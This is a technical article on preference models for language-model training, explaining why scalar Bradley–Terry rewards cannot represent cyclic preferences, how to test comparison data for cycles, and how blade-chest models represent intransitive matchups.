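# Preference models that score pairs of responses and can represent cyclic comparisons

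## Why one score per response cannot represent a cycle

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a judge will choose. Developers of large language models use preference models to turn human judgments into a training signal. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developer fits a preference model to thousands of these comparisons, then uses its predictions in place of annotators' judgments while training the language model. Comparisons suit this purpose because they are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores (Koriyama and Liang, 2026, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*).

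The usual choice is a scalar reward model, which gives each response one number, its reward, and predicts preferences from the differences between rewards. This works when people's preferences form a ranking, but sometimes judges favour response A over B, B over C, and C over A. These comparisons form a cycle and are called intransitive. No three numbers can reproduce a cycle like this, so researchers have built models that take a pair of responses and output the probability that one is preferred to the other.

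### How comparisons become rewards

The preference probability is the chance that a judge drawn from the relevant population prefers response A to response B for a given prompt. If two judges in three prefer A, it is 2/3. Much of the mathematics is simpler in log-odds, and the log-odds of the preference probability is the pair score:

s(A,B) = ln [ P(A over B) / (1 − P(A over B)) ]

An even split gives a pair score of 0, a two-thirds majority gives ln 2, or about 0.69, and a 90% majority gives about 2.20. Swapping the two responses in the two-thirds case changes the share from 2/3 to 1/3 and the score from 0.69 to −0.69. This property, s(A,B) = −s(B,A), is called skew-symmetry.

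In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each response has a single scalar reward, and the score for a pair is the difference between the two rewards, s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B). Applying the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to this difference gives the probability that A is preferred to B. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a special case of a general pair score.

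Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and training lowers its average over all comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the full derivation. If the response the annotator chose has a reward one point higher than the other's, the model gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If its reward is one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

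This formula assumes that annotators disagree only as noise around one shared set of utilities. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a randomly sampled annotator responds to the utilities of the two responses plus a bias of their own, and the formula follows if the biases have a standard logistic distribution.

Training then uses the rewards to adjust the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. In Koriyama and Liang's version, the optimal policy multiplies each response's old probability by e raised to its reward. If one response has one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other therefore grows by a factor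 of about 2.7, so any error in the rewards directly affects what the model writes.

### Where cycles come from

Cycles do not require confused annotators. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, traces the mathematical theory of voting to an example that the Marquis de Condorcet found more than two centuries ago, in which majorities go round in a circle although every voter is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply it to language models. Take three groups of annotators of equal size, each with a strict ranking of three responses:

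| Group | Ranking | Chooses between A and B | Chooses between B and C | Chooses between C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Last third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| All annotators | no ranking | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

The preferences in every row except the last are transitive, but the pooled preferences in the last row form a cycle, with a pair score of 0.69 at each step.

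The example splits the population into exact thirds, but a cycle does not require that. Three responses allow six rankings, and when Liu and colleagues simulated different divisions of a population among them, about 6% produced a cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, though it would be easy to read too much into that theorem.

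The result assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random from a distribution in which the ratio of any two responses' weights is bounded. It implies that a large set of responses contains at least one cycle, but a developer would still have to measure what share of comparisons the cycles affect.

We only need to study cycles of three responses, because without ties, every longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose, for example, that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

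A single judge can also produce a cycle by weighing different criteria for different pairs. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants differ by more than three IQ points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose B scores three points above A, and C three points above B, but A has the most experience and C the least. The employer chooses A over B and B over C for their experience, but C over A because C scores six points higher.

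Tversky looked for cyclic preferences in choices between gambles. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed likely to show them, and had each choose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. Across the five gambles, the payoff fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. For every pair of adjacent gambles, one participant chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of trials, yet chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble in only 15%. Six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant margin.

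Psychologists still dispute what this proves. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant a different true preference order. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines his data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and finds no unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals. Because Tversky preselected his participants, his results also can't be used to estimate how common such people are. The case for majority cycles is stronger, because counting votes among people who disagree can produce a cycle even if each person's preferences are transitive.

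Pooled comparisons may not reveal which source produced a cycle. If each response beats the next by a two-thirds majority, the votes could come from the three groups in the table, or from identical judges who each follow the cycle two times in three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The source makes no difference to predicting the next comparison, but it matters more if a developer wants to serve each group separately.

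### What happens when a scalar model meets a cycle

If one score r per response could represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the first two preferences would require r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), so r(A) > r(C). The third would require r(C) > r(A), which is a contradiction.

The argument does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Tversky makes the same point about any theory that gives each option one scale value. Liu and colleagues prove the converse, that if there are no ties or cycles, some set of rewards puts every pair in the right order. Scoring helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately does not help if the developer then adds the scores with fixed weights, because the total is still one number per response.

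Getting the probabilities right is a stricter demand than getting the order right. Under Bradley–Terry the three differences around a triangle must cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

So the three pair scores must also sum to zero, but in the three-group example they sum to about 2.08. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if all such cycle sums are zero. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an equivalent condition for Elo ratings, the single-number ratings used in chess.

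A non-zero sum does not by itself mean that the preferences are cyclic. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The ranking A, B, C matches all three majorities, but Bradley–Terry would predict from the first two figures that 69% prefer A to C. A zero sum also does not show that the judgments are good. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that scalar rewards can represent a uniform taste for concise answers or familiar formats, whether or not anyone would endorse that taste on reflection.

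Developers fit the model anyway, so one has to know what comes out. Take a symmetric cycle in which each favoured response wins with the same probability p and every pair appears equally often. Write d for the reward difference on a pair, in the direction of the cycle. The expected loss on that pair is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d) = −ln σ(d) + (1 − p)d

because −ln σ(−d) equals −ln σ(d) + d. Now add up the three pairs. The three differences sum to zero, so the terms in (1 − p)d cancel, and only the sum of −ln σ(d) remains. That function is strictly convex, which means that for a fixed total the sum is smallest when the three differences are equal. They must therefore all be zero. The best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair.

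The fit does not depend on p, so a cycle of 51% majorities gives the same fit as a cycle of certain wins. More data will not change it. With two-thirds majorities, the loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a model that outputs the true probabilities. With certain wins, the losses are 0.693 and zero.

Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, illustrate a cycle with certain outcomes using players who each always choose the same one of rock, paper or scissors. They warn that if rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, Bradley–Terry ranks rock first. If rock and scissors meet twice as often as each other pair, the fitted model gives rock a 60% chance against paper, to which it always loses. In preference data, the ranking can likewise depend on which responses a developer happened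 to pair up more often.

Some training runs will end with a strict ranking of the three responses, by such an accident or by noise. The ranking A, B, C predicts the majority correctly for A against B and for B against C, but wrongly for C against A. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also get two pairs right, and the reverse of each of these three rankings gets one right. These are the only six possible rankings, so the highest accuracy any scalar model can reach on a three-way cycle is two thirds, and a ranking picked at random averages one half.

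That ceiling measures agreement with the majority on each pair. Agreement with individual annotators is lower. In the three-group example, the best ranking matches 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the votes on the three pairs, an average of 56%, while a model that predicts the right direction for every pair matches 67%. The loss is smaller when fewer of the comparisons form cycles. If a dataset consists of separate triples and one in twenty is cyclic, a scalar model can still match 98% of the majorities.

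When training a policy, where a cycle falls among the responses matters as well as how often cycles occur. A Condorcet winner is a response that judges favour over every other response in head-to-head comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth wins 53%, 52% and 51% of its comparisons against them. A developer who only wants the best answer can ignore that cycle if the fitted rewards put the fourth response on top, which Bradley–Terry does not guarantee in general. The three-group example has no Condorcet winner. Equal rewards there leave the relative probabilities the policy gives A, B and C unchanged, while an accidental ranking pushes the policy towards one response even though two thirds of judges prefer another. The alternative is to aim for a mixture of responses called the von Neumann winner.

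Three families of models avoid assigning each response a single score. Blade-chest models, which come from sports and game rating, give each competitor an attack vector and a defence vector, and compute the pair score by comparing each competitor's attack vector with the other's defence vector. Joint rankers take the prompt and both responses as one input and predict which response judges prefer. Preference embedding models represent each response separately as a vector, then use a fixed skew-symmetric formula to compute a pair score from the two vectors.

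## Checking whether the comparisons are cyclic

A model that can represent cycles has more parameters than a scalar one and can fit noise as if it were preference. Before building one, a developer should check that the comparisons contain more cycles than chance would produce. This check requires data in which judges compared at least three responses to the same prompt with one another. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they cannot contain cycles.

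### Counting cycles against chance

The simplest check is to count the triples of responses that form a cycle. If three responses are equally good, a single vote on each pair is a coin flip. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. Collecting more votes on each pair does not lower this figure, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin flips is itself a fair coin flip.

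Collecting more votes per pair reduces the number of chance cycles when the responses differ in quality. If responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −1, one vote per pair produces a cycle 13% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes per pair lowers this to 2.6%.

Sparse votes also hide real cycles. In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, the favoured response in each pair gets two thirds of the votes. With one vote per pair, a third of such triples would appear cyclic on average, compared with a quarter if the responses were equally good. Among 100 separate triples of equally good responses, we would expect about 25 cycles, with a standard deviation of about four, so a count of 33 would be weak evidence of real cycles. With five votes per pair, about half of the triples in the example would appear cyclic.

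If the same three responses are compared repeatedly, the direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) shows that the zero-sum condition for Bradley–Terry holds exactly when the two directions around every loop are equally likely. Under Bradley–Terry with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, each direction has a probability of 6.4%. In the three-group example, the direction that matches the majorities is eight times as likely as the reverse.

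With more than three responses, one can count the cyclic triples from each response's number of wins, without checking every triple. A triple without a cycle contains exactly one response that beats the other two. A response with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting the sum of these numbers over all responses from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic triples. This number is Kendall's index, and computing it requires a result for every pair. Slater's index is the smallest number of results one must reverse to obtain a ranking.

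The number of cyclic triples can differ a lot from Slater's index, the smallest number of results that must be reversed to produce a ranking. Suppose five responses follow a ranking except that the last beats the first. Reversing that result restores the ranking, so Slater's index is 1, but the upset creates three cyclic triples, one with each response in between. Slater's index describes this case better, but Strang and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard, which limits it to small sets of responses.

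A real dataset mixes close pairs with lopsided ones, so no single percentage gives its chance level. A developer can estimate that level by simulation:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model and count the cyclic triples in the real data.
2. Draw a new vote for every recorded comparison from the fitted probability, keeping the same pairs and the same number of votes on each.
3. Count the cyclic triples in the simulated data, and repeat the simulation perhaps 1,000 times.

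If ten of the 1,000 simulated datasets contain at least as many cycles as the real one, Bradley–Terry preferences would produce that many cycles or more about 1% of the time.

This test can falsely detect cycles when votes are scarce. For example, if equally good responses are grouped into separate triples with one vote per pair, three quarters of the triples will form a ranking by chance. The fitted model gives those rankings a probability of 1, so simulating votes from it never produces a cycle in those triples. The other quarter get equal rewards and produce cycles a quarter of the time. The simulation therefore predicts cycles in about 6% of triples when the data contain 25%, and the result looks like strong evidence of cyclic preferences even though there are none. Fitting the rewards on one set of votes and simulating another avoids the circularity of testing the rewards against the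 votes used to fit them. Pairs without votes should stay empty in both the observed and simulated counts, since Strang and colleagues show that filling gaps by random sampling exaggerates intransitivity.

### Splitting the scores into a ranking and a circulation

Counting cyclic triples treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, also use the size of each preference. They split the pair scores into a part that comes from a ranking and a remainder that flows around loops, which we call the circulation.

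Suppose s(A,B) = 2, s(B,C) = 1 and s(C,A) = 0.6. If every pair has a score, each response's strength is the average of its row of scores, counting zero for the response against itself. For A this is (0 + 2 − 0.6)/3 = 0.467. For B it is (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −0.333, and for C it is (0.6 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.133. Subtracting the differences in strength from the original scores leaves the circulation:

| Pair | Pair score | Difference in strength | Circulation |
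|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B over C | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| C over A | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The circulation on each edge of a triangle is a third of the sum of the three scores. It is orthogonal to the part given by the strengths, so the sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original scores. The squared scores sum to 5.36 and the squared circulations to 4.32, so about 81% of the total is cyclic. The strengths rank C above B, even though 73% of judges prefer B to C.

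If some pairs have no votes, Jiang and colleagues find the strengths by least squares over the pairs that do, which takes little computation even for large datasets. They also separate local circulation, around triangles, from circulation that appears only around longer loops. Their example is gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all prefer the second group to the first. Only the ranking between the two groups is then reliable. If a developer's data look like this, a scalar model can still tell good responses from bad ones and will fail mainly on responses of similar quality.

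The 81% should also be compared with a chance level. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) shows that for m responses, the ranking has m − 1 dimensions and the circulation has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. If the scores are pure noise of equal size on every pair, the expected cyclic share is therefore (m − 2)/m, which is a third for three responses and 80% for ten. The simulated datasets that give a chance level for the cycle count can also give one for this share. Log-odds are infinite when a vote is unanimous, so a developer with few votes per pair has to smooth the percentages before converting them to log-odds.

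Hamilton and colleagues also prove that the ratings depend on which pairs judges compare whenever the circulation is not zero. In the example above, if judges compare only A with B and B with C, the ratings must match those two scores, so A comes first. B comes first if they compare only B with C and C with A, and C comes first if they compare only C with A and A with B. As a rough check, a developer can refit the scalar model with different pairs left out and see whether the order changes by more than sampling error would explain.

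### Transitive data that Bradley–Terry still gets wrong

Circulation does not prove that there is a cycle. As the previous section showed, three 60% majorities can follow the ranking A, B, C without fitting Bradley–Terry. The mismatch is larger if 95% of judges prefer A to C, because Bradley–Terry still predicts 69% from the other two majorities. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit is 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 85% for A over C. About 17% of the squared score is circulation, although no majority contradicts the ranking. The data are transitive, but they are not additive because the score for A over C is not the sum of the scores for A over B and B over C.

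Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the majority preferring A to C to be larger than both of the others. The 60%, 60% and 95% example meets both conditions, and a scalar model could fit it using a different curve instead of the logistic function.

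A model that turns reward differences into probabilities through one increasing curve cannot fit some transitive data. For example, if A beats B 55% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, the model must give B and C the same reward. It then predicts that B beats C 50% of the time, even if the actual rate is 95%.

Bradley–Terry also wrongly puts B first in this case, although A is the Condorcet winner. When every pair has the same number of votes, its ranking follows the average win rate, which is 55% for A and 70% for B. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of games with this problem.

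To fit transitive data that fail the Bradley–Terry test, they give each player a consistency as well as a strength. The pair score is the difference in strength multiplied by both consistencies. In the example, strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.068, 2 and 1, reproduce all three percentages. A has the highest strength, but its low consistency keeps its contests close to even. The result is still a ranking, so data that fail the test because consistency varies do not require a policy that mixes responses.

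A developer can distinguish cyclic data from data that are only non-additive by checking the signs of the pair scores as well as the size of the circulation. The data are cyclic if the estimated majorities form loops and the intervals around them exclude 50%. If the circulation is large but the majorities fit a ranking, the data are only non-additive.

### Cycles that the data collection creates

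Some cycles come from the way a developer collects the votes. A judge who always picks the response shown first will produce a cycle if the developer shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. If the developer shows A before C instead, the same judge will rank A first, B second, and C third. If the order within each pair is random, a quarter of triples will be cyclic, just as if coin flips had decided the votes.

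A milder preference for the first position has the same effect on the scores. If the first position adds 0.5 to the log-odds and the responses are equally good, the loop above has three majorities of 62% and a circulation of 0.5 on every edge. Collecting more votes in the same orders would only make the false cycle look more certain, but showing each pair in both orders exposes the position bias.

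Pooling annotators needs more care, because some of the cycles it produces are real. The cycle in the three-group example is real, and a model of that population's preference probabilities should represent it.

False cycles can arise when different people judge different pairs. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. The population then prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each by 60%. But if the annotators who compare A with C come mostly from the minority, C will beat A in the data, and the three majorities will form a cycle that does not exist in the population. Assigning annotators to pairs at random removes this bias. Having each annotator judge all three pairs is better still, because the developer can then count cycles in each person's judgments separately from cycles among the majorities.

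### How common cycles are

Spearing and colleagues fitted nine seasons of American League baseball with a model that lets pairs of teams depart from Bradley–Terry. For the 2018 season, they gave plain Bradley–Terry a prior probability of 14%, and its estimated posterior probability was zero. Over the nine seasons, the average loss on held-out games was about 0.676 for Bradley–Terry and 0.646 for their model, compared with 0.693 for giving each team a 50% chance.

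This is good evidence against Bradley–Terry but weaker evidence of cycles. Spearing and colleagues define intransitivity as any departure from the Bradley–Terry log-odds, which includes non-additive log-odds that produce no cycles. Their model also groups teams of similar skill, so part of its advantage may come from less overfitting.

Bertrand and colleagues checked for cycles in chess and the strategy game StarCraft II. They used more than 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and more than 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They fitted a model to each dataset that gives each player two numbers and whose predictions must form either a complete ranking or a loop through all the players. With few games per pair, the chess results did not look fully transitive. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, the model recovered a complete ranking. StarCraft II looked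 less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

They conclude that real games are mostly transitive but not additive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), by contrast, cites Sanjaya and colleagues, who found violations of transitivity in human chess. Both findings can be right, because a model with one dominant pattern can describe chess as a ranking even if smaller cycles remain among particular players.

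For human preferences, Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, counted cyclic triples in several public datasets. They did not compare the counts with chance, but dividing the number of records by the number of possible pairs gives an idea of how much noise to expect:

| Dataset | Items | Records per possible pair | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
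| Sushi, small set | 10 | 2,222 | 0% |
| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% |
| Jester (jokes) | 100 | 180 | 1.77% |
| Street Fighter IV characters | 35 | 8 | 23.86% |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 5 | 26.87% |

Datasets with fewer votes have higher rates of cyclic triples, as noise would produce, but the datasets also differ in subject and size. The highest figures need particular caution. If judges compare every pair of 100 items without ties, at most 25.8% of the triples can be cyclic, so the 26.87% figure must result from ties or the method of counting. The well-sampled human datasets all have rates below 2%.

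There are fewer measurements on human comparisons of language-model outputs. The best evidence on these outputs comes from language models that judge them in place of people. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to remove non-transitive preferences from a judge's training data, and describes such preferences as a significant problem even for advanced judges such as GPT-4.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured non-transitivity in two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each model judged answers from four trios of language models. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, ran each order twice, and averaged the judge's probabilities. They counted violations of transitivity in two ways. The broad count treats an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and includes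 cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. The strict count has no ties, so it includes only cycles.

| Quality gaps in the trio | GPT-4-Turbo, broad | GPT-4-Turbo, strict | GPT-3.5-Turbo, broad | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
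| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The result depends more on how a violation is defined than on which three models are compared. For GPT-4-Turbo as judge, violations are most common when the three models are similar in quality, which is also when noise would produce the most cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo has many violations under the broad definition but few strict cycles. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on at least one pair, and averaging the two orders left many near-ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then determined the ranking. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low count does not show that a judge is good.

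In the trio with small gaps, cycles were rarer when presentation order didn't change the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of these had a cycle. Of the other 588 instructions, 22 had one. Order bias probably explains part of the difference, but the 217 are also likely to be the instructions where one answer was clearly better, which makes chance cycles rare.

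Xu and colleagues argue that the cycles left among order-consistent instructions reflect the judge's own criteria, though for this trio their evidence is a single case. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order, raising the number of order-consistent instructions to 301, but did not make it more transitive, as the total number of cycles rose from 23 to 47.

The cycles almost vanished when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. They found no cycle in the overall win rates of 20 language models when they compared each pair in both orders. When they used a random order and a single call for each comparison, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat and Claude 3 Opus. Smaller departures from additivity remained even with both orders. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry would therefore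 predict that GPT-4-Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A leaderboard can look transitive even when individual prompts contain cycles, and a reward model has to score responses to individual prompts.

Both judges are several generations old, so their rates may not hold for current judges, but they give a rough sense of scale. If 2.86% of separate triples are cyclic, the best possible scalar model still predicts the majority preference correctly on 99% of pairs. On data like these, a richer model could improve accuracy by at most one percentage point. It could help more if it also corrects the probabilities of non-additive pairs, or if training keeps producing responses of similar quality, where GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most frequent. Developers should therefore run these checks on responses sampled from the policy in training, since an older dataset with wide gaps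 in quality may understate how common cycles are.

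## Blade-chest models from sports and game rating

If the checks find real cycles, the developer needs a model whose pair scores do not have to sum to zero around a triangle. The simplest option is to give every pair its own probability. This can represent any cycle, but 100 competitors require 4,950 probabilities, and, as Makhijani and Ugander point out, data on other pairs do not help predict the result for a pair that has never met.

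Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published a compromise in 2016, the blade-chest model. It gives each competitor two vectors of d numbers, a blade that represents its attack and a chest that represents its defence and where it is vulnerable. Most versions add a scalar strength, which works like a Bradley–Terry reward. With d = 2 and strengths, 100 competitors need 500 numbers. The competitors can be tennis players, video game characters, or things that people compare, such as jokes or types of sushi.

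### Two formulas for the pair score

Chen and Joachims proposed two versions. The inner-product version is

s(A,B) = blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A) + r(A) − r(B)

where r is the strength. The dot product blade(A)·chest(B) multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when A's blade points towards B's chest. The other dot product does the same for B's attack on A. The score is skew-symmetric whatever the vectors are. If every blade and chest is zero, only the strengths remain and the model is Bradley–Terry.

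The sign of the matchup term varies between papers. Makhijani and Ugander subtract the two dot products in the opposite order, which is equivalent to swapping the names "blade" and "chest". If vectors fitted under one convention are used under the other, the effect of every matchup is reversed.

The distance version treats blades and chests as points in space:

s(A,B) = |blade(B) − chest(A)|² − |blade(A) − chest(B)|² + r(A) − r(B)

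A has the advantage when its blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's. Expanding the two squares gives

|blade(B) − chest(A)|² = |blade(B)|² + |chest(A)|² − 2 blade(B)·chest(A)

|blade(A) − chest(B)|² = |blade(A)|² + |chest(B)|² − 2 blade(A)·chest(B)

Now write u(X) for |chest(X)|² − |blade(X)|². Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

2 [blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A)] + u(A) − u(B)

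The distance version therefore equals twice the inner-product version plus the difference between the two competitors' values of u. If both versions include strengths, they can produce exactly the same pair scores, because the strengths can absorb u and longer vectors can absorb the factor of two. Fitted models can still differ, because fitting updates the coordinates differently in each version. Gu, Duan and Kashima, in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*, report that the inner-product version predicts better in practice.

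### Rock, paper, scissors in two dimensions

Place the chests of rock, scissors and paper at three points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 120° apart. Then place each blade on the chest of the move it beats:

| Move | Chest | Blade | The blade lies on the chest of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | Scissors |
| Scissors | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | (−0.5, −0.87) | (1, 0) | Rock |

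Rock's blade and scissors' chest are the same unit vector, so their dot product is 1. Scissors' blade and rock's chest are unit vectors 120° apart, so their dot product is −0.5. With equal strengths, the inner-product score for rock against scissors is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so rock wins 82% of the time. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock by the same margin. The three scores sum to 4.5, whereas under Bradley–Terry they would have to sum to zero.

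In the distance version, rock's blade is at distance 0 from scissors' chest, and the squared distance from scissors' blade to rock's chest is 3. The score is 3, so rock wins 95% of the time. By the expansion, this score is twice the inner-product score, because all the vectors have length 1 and u is zero for every move.

Longer vectors make the matchups in a cycle more lopsided. Multiplying all the vectors by 0.68 lowers the inner-product score to 0.69, which reproduces the two-thirds majorities of the three-group example. Unequal strengths can change the win rates without breaking the cycle. If rock has a strength of 1 and the others have 0, rock beats scissors 92% of the time, but paper still beats rock 62% of the time.

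Gu and colleagues show that a cycle like this needs only one dimension (d = 1), so each competitor has one blade number and one chest number. If three competitors have the (blade, chest) pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each beats the next, and the last beats the first, with a score of 0.87, or 70% of the time. More elaborate patterns need more dimensions. Setting d to half the number of competitors, rounded down, is enough to reproduce any set of pair scores exactly. For 35 video game characters, that means d = 17, or 1,190 coordinates to describe 595 pair scores, which is enough to fit the noise in every score.

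### Fitting the vectors

The loss for one comparison is the same as for Bradley–Terry, −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. Training usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the vectors slightly after each comparison. Suppose A beats B, and the inner-product version had given A a probability p. Each step then does four things:

- It adds a multiple of B's chest to A's blade.
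- It adds the same multiple of A's blade to B's chest.
- It subtracts that multiple of A's chest from B's blade.
- It subtracts that multiple of B's blade from A's chest.

The multiple is the learning rate times (1 − p), so surprising results move the vectors further. In the example above, the step is proportional to 0.18 if rock beats scissors and to 0.82 if scissors wins.

With these updates, training has to start from random vectors. If all the blade and chest vectors start at zero, they stay at zero, and training changes only the strengths.

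Random starts can lead to different final fits. For Bradley–Terry, the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model that predicts from one parameter vector per competitor cannot both have a concave log-likelihood and represent a cycle. Suppose the log-likelihood were concave, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 82% of the time. Averaging the parameter vectors over the three contests gives (A + B + C)/3 for the first-named competitors and (B + C + A)/3 for the second-named, which is the same vector. Concavity would require the first average to beat the second at least 82% of the time, but a competitor wins 50% of the time against an identical one.

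Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate the pair scores directly instead of estimating vectors that generate them. To prevent overfitting, they arrange the scores in a matrix and cap the sum of its singular values. This limits how many strong independent patterns the matrix can contain but allows many weak ones, whereas blade-chest models set a strict limit on the number of patterns through the vector dimension d. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores and the cap keeps the problem convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at an inferior fit.

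They also prove a bound on the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The bound halves when each competitor has met four times as many opponents, and no method can improve on that rate in general. However, their method has to handle many scores, about 1.9 million for 1,958 players.

Blade-chest training needs protection against overfitting. In *Blade-chest*, the notes to his software, Chen offers a penalty on the lengths of the vectors, a penalty on the distance between blade and chest, or both. If every competitor's blade equals its own chest, the two attacks cancel in every pair and only the strengths matter, so a strong distance penalty pulls the model towards Bradley–Terry. The default is no penalty, so a user has to choose one.

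Chen's program splits the records at random into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. A developer can use the validation records to compare several values of the penalty and of d, including d = 0, which gives plain Bradley–Terry if the strengths are kept.

### Why the coordinates have no meaning of their own

It is tempting to read a player's blade as a profile of attacking skills, but many different sets of vectors give identical predictions. In the inner-product version, one can double every blade and halve every chest, or rotate all the vectors together. One can even replace each blade by the old chest and each chest by the old blade with its sign reversed:

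chest(A)·(−blade(B)) − chest(B)·(−blade(A)) = blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A)

Every prediction stays the same, although "attack" and "vulnerability" have changed places. Spearing and colleagues note that the vectors can also absorb the strengths. This takes one extra dimension, in which the blade coordinate equals the strength and the chest coordinate is 1 for everyone. That dimension contributes r(A)·1 − r(B)·1, which is the difference in strengths.

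The model is therefore less flexible than its number of coordinates suggests. For n competitors without strengths, the inner-product version has 2dn coordinates, but these can be changed in d(2d + 1) independent ways without affecting the predictions, provided n is at least 2d. With 35 competitors and d = 5, the model has 350 coordinates but only 295 effective parameters. Spearing and colleagues give a higher count of 2d(n − 1), which can't be right in small cases. With three competitors and d = 1, it gives four parameters, but there are only three pair scores. Because different coordinates can give the same predictions, it is best to compare fitted models by their predicted probabilities.

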